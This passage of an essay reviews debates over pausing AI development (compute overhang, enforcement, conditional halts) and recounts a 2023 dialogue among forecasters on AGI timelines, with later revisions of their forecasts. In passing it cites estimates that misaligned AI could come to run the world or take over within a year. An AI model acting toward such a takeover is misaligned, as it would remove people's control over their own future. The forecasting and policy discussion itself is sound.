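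The size of the jump after a pause also depends on the type of pause. At the usual rates, effective compute would jump by a factor of only 1.6 after a six-month halt, or 2.3 if budgets keep growing. A fixed cap on the FLOP in a training run lets algorithms keep improving, so after four years a run at the cap would already have 16 times its old effective compute. Removing the cap would then multiply effective compute by a further 3 on the old budget, or 48 on the new one. A fixed cap therefore produces a smaller jump than a complete stop, but allows more progress while it lasts.

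### Would progress catch up?

In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts compared two simple models. In one, developers catch up after a pause to the trend they would have followed without it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a four-year pause delays everything by four years and causes no jump. He expected an outcome between the two. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, data and staff, and help with research. A pause would interrupt all of this, so full catch-up is unlikely.

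Even if AI abilities jump after a pause, they can still arrive later than they would have without it. A LessWrong user who thought an overhang very likely made this point in the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. People would have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but less time to adapt as it arrived. How to weigh these depends on what people could do with the extra years.

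Governments could also lift the limits gradually. Belrose replied that the amount of compute that developers could legally use would still grow faster than usual, and that politics would probably make the process rushed or haphazard. Her first point is correct, but the effect might be modest. If developers cleared a 780-fold backlog over ten years while the underlying trend continued, effective compute would grow about 10-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold. Governments could avoid this faster growth by letting the cap rise at the usual rate and never allowing a full catch-up, but developers would then have a lasting incentive to evade the cap.

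In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs for cases in which something external stopped a technology's progress and the technology then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest he found was the land speed record, which made little progress from 1939 to 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put those engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and then stalled again.

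Heninger suggested that overhangs are rare because governments tend to extend temporary bans and keep some restrictions afterwards, and because investors and talented people leave the field. He expected AI progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies depend on research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. LessWrong users proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample, since it restricted battleships until 1936 and the US Navy grew enormously during the Second World War. Heninger found the tonnage data unreliable, wrong by about a factor of ten in places. The case is also weak because the United States would have built many ships after Pearl Harbor with or without an earlier treaty. But governments have rarely stopped an important technology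 and later allowed it again, so the lack of precedents is not strong evidence against an overhang.

A LessWrong commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* argued that labs with fast-growing compute neglect the harder efficiency gains, and that a cap on compute would push them to find those gains. Some of the new methods might work even better at larger scales, so that progress after the cap would overshoot the old trend. Stein-Perlman doubted that labs were leaving such gains unexplored, but neither had measurements to settle the disagreement.

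### Using up the overhang by racing ahead

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the overhang argument, that developers should scale up as fast as possible. They reasoned that if the best AI always needs much of the world's computing power, no breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of fast copies. According to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used this argument in 2023 and later rushed to build far more computing hardware.

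Altman's later conduct does not show that the argument was wrong, but the page also describes two technical problems with it. AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might discover algorithms that let many more copies run on the same machines. And if training needs more computing power than running the finished AI, hardware becomes available for copies when training ends. Racing ahead makes progress smoother only by bringing dangerous systems closer. In the four-year example, developers who never stop reach the 780-fold level at least as soon as developers who pause, and sooner if catch-up is incomplete.

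Unspent money that companies could put into training is a different kind of overhang, and they can use it up within a few years even without a pause.

### Safety research, other countries and enforcement

Belrose also argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study, and she thought most of the theory they produced then had been useless or misleading. A pause in 2023, however, would still have left them GPT-4. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and that he could not rule out a modest scale-up producing a catastrophically dangerous one.

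Their disagreement depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Belrose believed developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, partly because they can read and adjust everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built such AI soon and on roughly the current path. Even people who agreed with him had a reason to wait before pausing. Stein-Perlman thought time for safety research was worth more shortly before dangerous models arrive, when existing models would resemble them more closely. However, any jump in capabilities after a late pause would start from a more capable model.

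A pause in only some countries could also move development elsewhere. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join labs abroad, other governments to try to overtake the pausing countries, and illegal labs to rent foreign computers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, shared some of these worries, although he thought a global, enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he called the effects of a Western pause without limits on chips "more ambiguous", because it could lead to faster catch-up later and drive development into laxer jurisdictions.

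Karnofsky distinguished such partial pauses by their political support. He thought a US law that stopped larger runs until scientists could bound the risk would probably be good if it had broad public backing, even without limits on chips. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was poorly enforced and the next administration was likely to overturn it. This seems the right distinction for judging an overhang, because a pause that lasts until safeguards are ready is less likely to end suddenly than one that depends on an election.

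Enforcing a pause gets harder every year. After four years of progress at the usual rates, a model that cost $60 million to train would cost about $1.25 million, so regulators would have to watch many more potential developers. Belrose also expected labs to exploit loopholes, for instance by training models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

Matthew Barnett was more worried about a pause that never ended. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end. Germany's 2011 pause on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought that keeping AI paused for decades might require a global police state, and that the longer a pause lasted, the larger the jump would be if it failed. A pause that held would produce no jump,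 so critics can reasonably fear both outcomes but can't count the full harm of both against the same pause.

Karnofsky and Christiano favoured conditional halts partly because people who disagreed about the risk could still agree on when to stop. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Christiano thought that very good policies, together with international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold. A commenter found this implausible because such policies would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano replied that they would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. A conditional halt that long could lead to as large a jump in AI capabilities as any other pause of the same length.

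### From pauses to agreed limits

Governments did not impose the moratorium, and developers went on to train larger models. Conditional halts were more successful. By October 2023 Anthropic had promised to meet stated safety and security conditions before scaling past certain danger levels. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

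Another option was to slow progress without stopping it. The 2023 letter quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast training compute grows. That October, Christiano suggested that governments could limit the growth of effective compute to give society "a smoother ramp".

Effective compute includes gains from algorithms as well as from chips, so a limit on its growth would cover algorithmic progress that a cap on FLOP misses. Improvements in chips and algorithms could still accumulate under the limit, but developers could use them only at the permitted rate, and a jump would follow only if the limit failed or governments lifted it suddenly. To enforce the limit, regulators would have to count FLOP and estimate how much each developer's algorithms had improved.

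## Why Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed about dates

The value of a pause or a limit depends on how soon dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil had each spent hundreds of hours on that question, and in November 2023 their forecasts were decades apart. Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, put two questions to them in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue posted on 10 November.

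Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed two questions. They spent most of their time on the first, which was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). The second question was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy. World energy use has grown only about tenfold in the past century, and Erdil distrusted any argument that implied a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo thought that how wild a conclusion seemed was a poor guide to whether it was true.

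Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much compute AGI needs and when developers could afford it, with Davidson's adjustment for AI that helps with research. They disagreed about the inputs. Erdil wasn't sure this was the right way to forecast.

### Compute and long tasks

Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute needed for AGI was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He had lost enthusiasm for the brain comparisons in Bio Anchors, and he doubted that AI needs much training on long-horizon tasks such as running a company, where feedback can take months or years. Training would take an enormous amount of compute if AI needed as many examples of these tasks as of short ones.

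He proposed a great deal of short-horizon training with some long tasks as a "cherry on top", for example 100 trillion exercises in predicting the next moment plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If each prediction covers a second of experience, the predictions total 10^14 seconds and the long tasks add at most the same again, so they at most double the compute. In the medium-horizon case of Cotra's old report, as he remembered it, the average exercise lasted 10^4 to 10^6 seconds, which would take 10,000 to a million times as much compute as the short exercises alone.

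Cotra had already accepted most of this, and by 2023 she treated language models trained on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering, as the default route. The remaining disagreement was about how much more training compute and time would be needed. Kokotajlo did not believe that GPT-4 was 4 orders of magnitude of training compute, or ten years, away from a system that could do a remote OpenAI engineer's job at ten times human speed. Cotra thought 4 orders of magnitude sounded roughly right, which would mean a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Erdil expected runs of 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP within five to ten years, and doubted that even 10^30 FLOP would produce AI that could substitute for people at most tasks.

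### Learning unfamiliar things

One reason Cotra thought AI would need more compute was that models were poor at in-context learning, which means learning a new task from the prompt without further training. GPT-3 had drawn attention for translating after seeing a few examples, but it already knew English and French, and learned from the examples only that it should translate. GPT-4 was better, and could learn a party game from an explanation. Neither came close to humans, who can learn to run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah.

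Cotra did not think AI had to match this before it could transform research. She compared the AI engineers she expected to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. Developers would train such systems on the specific work they wanted done. The systems would handle new situations and odd or hostile inputs poorly, so developers would need larger models or more human effort to compensate. Kokotajlo accepted these weaknesses but thought a large group of AI agents could notice its own errors and recover from them. When he pictured AI research concretely, much of it looked like coding, which GPT-4 already did well.

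Erdil gave the same weakness much more weight. He cited reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe, though LessWrong readers who tried it found that the model followed the rules but missed winning moves. He expected the AI of the 2030s to be very good at some things and strangely incompetent at others, which would keep it from taking over research or most of the economy.

Erdil would have changed his view substantially if an AI trained on platform and adventure games could play a first-person shooter decently after an hour of practice. Cotra said that seeing transfer this strong would bring her close to Kokotajlo's dates, although she leaned slightly against its happening within the next few years or the decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Erdil expected AI able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online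 games shop, by 2027. Such an AI might need long practice at each game, so it would not strictly meet the 2023 condition, but it would be far more capable than an AI that fails at tic-tac-toe.

### From a capable model to a useful one

Cotra had been surprised for years by how few good products people built on language models. The products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. She took this as evidence that getting things to work is slow and involves many details, and she suspected Kokotajlo of assuming that if he could see how to do something, it was only a few years away.

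Kokotajlo conceded that he had assumed at least one lab would pursue the fastest route to AGI with full energy, and that none had. He concluded that the main bottleneck of the next five years might be "schlep" (tedious work) and the labs' lack of conviction. He found this slightly scary, presumably because labs can overcome both faster than they can build chip factories. But he thought these obstacles would delay AGI by only a few years, because a lab using AI internally does not have to polish it for the public, and AI that can do an engineer's job can also do much of the tedious work.

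Habryka asked how more engineers would help if progress came mainly from computing power. Kokotajlo replied that about half of progress came from better algorithms, and that a remote AI engineer would make his team at OpenAI about ten times faster. If so, and if algorithmic work overall sped up tenfold while compute kept growing at the same rate, progress would be about 5.5 times faster. Cotra expected a tenfold gain eventually, but not from the first system that looked like an engineer, since labs would have to reorganise their work around it.

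### Room to spend

In 2023, AI companies were still spending far less on training than they could, so they could multiply their training compute by buying more chips. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, companies would have to build more data centres, chip factories and the equipment that goes into them, and growth in training compute would slow.

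Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote workers would arrive before progress slowed. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. People who agree about almost everything can give dates many years apart if one expects AGI just before the slowdown and the other just after. Cotra described the difference between 25% and 50% as one bit of evidence that one of them had seen and the other hadn't. In odds it is a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits, which is still a small difference.

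Cotra's timing looks a little early. At the faster of the two spending rates in Epoch AI's model, the largest training run does not cost $10 billion until around 2028.

### Whether delays add or multiply

Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo's dates did not allow enough for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo suggested that he would adjust for it by adding about three years to an estimate, while they would multiply the estimate. Erdil agreed that he would multiply any estimate, including one for AGI, unless he had a strong subject-specific reason not to.

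Kokotajlo answered that the law describes plans. People who imagine a series of steps forget what can go wrong between them, but nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend such as Moore's law to be safe. His early scenarios consisted of imagined steps, so he doubled the time they would take. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, and therefore said 2027. His later scenarios were closer to trend extrapolation, and he found it very implausible that he should add 15 years to his median.

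The distinction is sound, but it helps his case less than he suggested. His median depended on the early scenarios, and nothing in the argument justifies a multiplier of two rather than, for example, five, which would have given 2033.

Cotra added that when the question is whether something takes more than four years, almost any doubt favours "more". She admitted that one could say the same of twenty years, but she could think of many more large social changes that took twenty years than four.

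### If the compute framework is wrong

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think something like Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. If he had been certain of this, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he fell back on the long timescales of technologies that seem possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

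A rough calculation shows how Erdil's 50% trust in the framework turns a median of 13 years into one of 40. Suppose that, if the framework is right, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 13 years and an 85% chance within 40. At 50% trust, this case contributes about 42 of the 50 percentage points needed for a 40-year median. The case where the framework is wrong has to contribute only the other 8, so he must have given AGI about a 15% chance of arriving within 40 years in that case. This is consistent with his stated one-in-three chance that AGI takes more than 75 years and one-in-five chance that it takes more than 175. His trust in the framework affected his date more than any other single number in the dialogue. With a smooth curve through the same two points, raising it from 50% to 70% would have lowered his median to a little over 20 years.

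Cotra thought 50% was too low. She argued that growing compute could lead to AGI in many ways, from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution, and that past forecasters who had followed compute, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had come closest. Erdil was less impressed by Moravec's forecast. As he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain around 2010, and if Cotra's median was right, the wait from 1988 would be about twice as long as Moravec thought. Erdil also recalled overlooking a flaw in the evolutionary estimate in Bio Anchors. The flaw turned out not to matter, but he concluded that he could miss things, and said he trusted his own reasoning less than the other two trusted theirs.

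Kokotajlo pressed Erdil on why ordinary engineering should take 30 more years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil ruled out 300 because hardware would improve so much in that time, but otherwise said his date reflected the bets he would intuitively accept. Because the forecast rests largely on intuition, it is hard to dispute or learn from.

### A scenario with probabilities attached

Near the end of the discussion, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario leading to superintelligence in 2026 and asked Cotra and Erdil what chance they would give to AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage of it.

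| Stage | When | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Late 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Q1 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 reads screens and uses a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Q3 2024 | Its developer trains it as a general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Q1 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
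| 4 | Q3 2025 | Millions treat it as a co-worker, and lab researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Q1 2026 | Its successor does basically all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Q3 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo started at even odds, Cotra at one to four and Erdil at about one to sixteen. By stage 4, the odds would have risen 9-fold for Kokotajlo, 12-fold for Cotra and 7-fold for Erdil. They would have learned nearly the same amount from two years of fast progress, but would still have disagreed because their starting odds were so different.

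At stage 5 the odds roughly double for Kokotajlo and Cotra, but rise 44-fold for Erdil. Erdil had taken the stage to mean that AI did all the work of running a lab, which he considered AGI almost by definition. Cotra had taken it to mean that AI did the machine-learning research while people managed it. Erdil said that on Cotra's reading he might change his stage 4 estimate only slightly, or not at all. His estimate would then have stayed near 30%, while the others' were around 90%.

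The misunderstanding showed that their main disagreement was over whether AI that can automate AI research would soon be able to do everything else. Kokotajlo and Cotra thought it would, within a few years at most. Erdil did not expect AI to automate AI research before it could do everything else, and if it did, he would not have assumed that the other abilities would soon follow.

### How the forecasts held up

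In the future Erdil considered typical, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and individual labs would earn around $30 billion a year in about ten years. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years after his forecast. Revenue also grew much faster than he expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue, the current rate projected over a year, at around $10 billion after tenfold yearly growth. Even at the five- to sevenfold growth the project assumed a few months later, it would pass $30 billion by about the end of 2026, seven years early.

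Kokotajlo's scenario was somewhat too fast. Ryan Greenblatt, reviewing the dialogue in early 2025, found the scenario more bullish than 2024 had turned out, but not hugely so. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant it as a thought experiment and that his median had been 2027. He later judged that events had reached roughly stage 4 of the scenario, a few months behind its schedule. The scenario's date for superintelligence, the third quarter of 2026, passed without it, and his median has not yet been reached.

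Kokotajlo and Erdil also identified a narrower test of their disagreement. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not code, expected that within four years AI assistants would be able to build and run most of the machine-learning experiments he designed. Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15 years. Coding agents were widely useful by early 2026, so Kokotajlo looks likely to be right.

All three reviewed their forecasts in early 2025. Cotra had funded tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours. She had expected models to master these tasks in two to three years, but they seemed on course to do so in one to one and a half. A commenter objected that on one of these tests, which covered cybersecurity, models had failed every attempt at almost all the tasks that took people more than 40 minutes. Others replied that those times came from the fastest professional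 teams, and that ordinary experts would need longer.

Cotra shortened her timeline to about Greenblatt's, which he placed halfway between her 2023 estimate of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4. The geometric mean of those two estimates is about 7 years. One observation favored a longer timeline. She had expected an AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, but she still had none worth using.

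Erdil shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30. Revenue and reasoning had advanced two or three times as fast as he had expected, but he did not shorten his estimate by the same factor because coherence over long tasks and the ability to act independently had improved at close to the rate he had projected. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* gives a similar date, around 2055 to 2060, as his April 2025 median for US economic growth above 5% a year. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 2027 because faster progress on agents and slower releases of large new models roughly offset each other.

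### Later views

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. His median for AGI had fallen from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by December 2022, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The release of GPT-4 three months later did not change it. His median later moved back to 2028 in February 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. His forecast then put AGI almost five years away, further than the four years he gave in the dialogue, although the project defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

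The project soon reversed this slippage. In April 2026 it moved its medians for that milestone about 1.5 years earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. This put Kokotajlo's median around the middle of 2029. A few months later the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and shortened its forecasts slightly again. These later forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a pause would delay the actual dates.

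Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters revised their dates in November 2026 after a new METR report. One was Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. In the dialogue, Cotra had guessed that his timelines were a bit longer than hers, because he put so much weight on things being hard and slow.

Of the three, Erdil has changed his forecast by the most years. Patel reports that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, compared with the 2063 he gave for remote jobs alone. Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, compared with a factor of sixteen in 2023, when the question was AGI by 2027.
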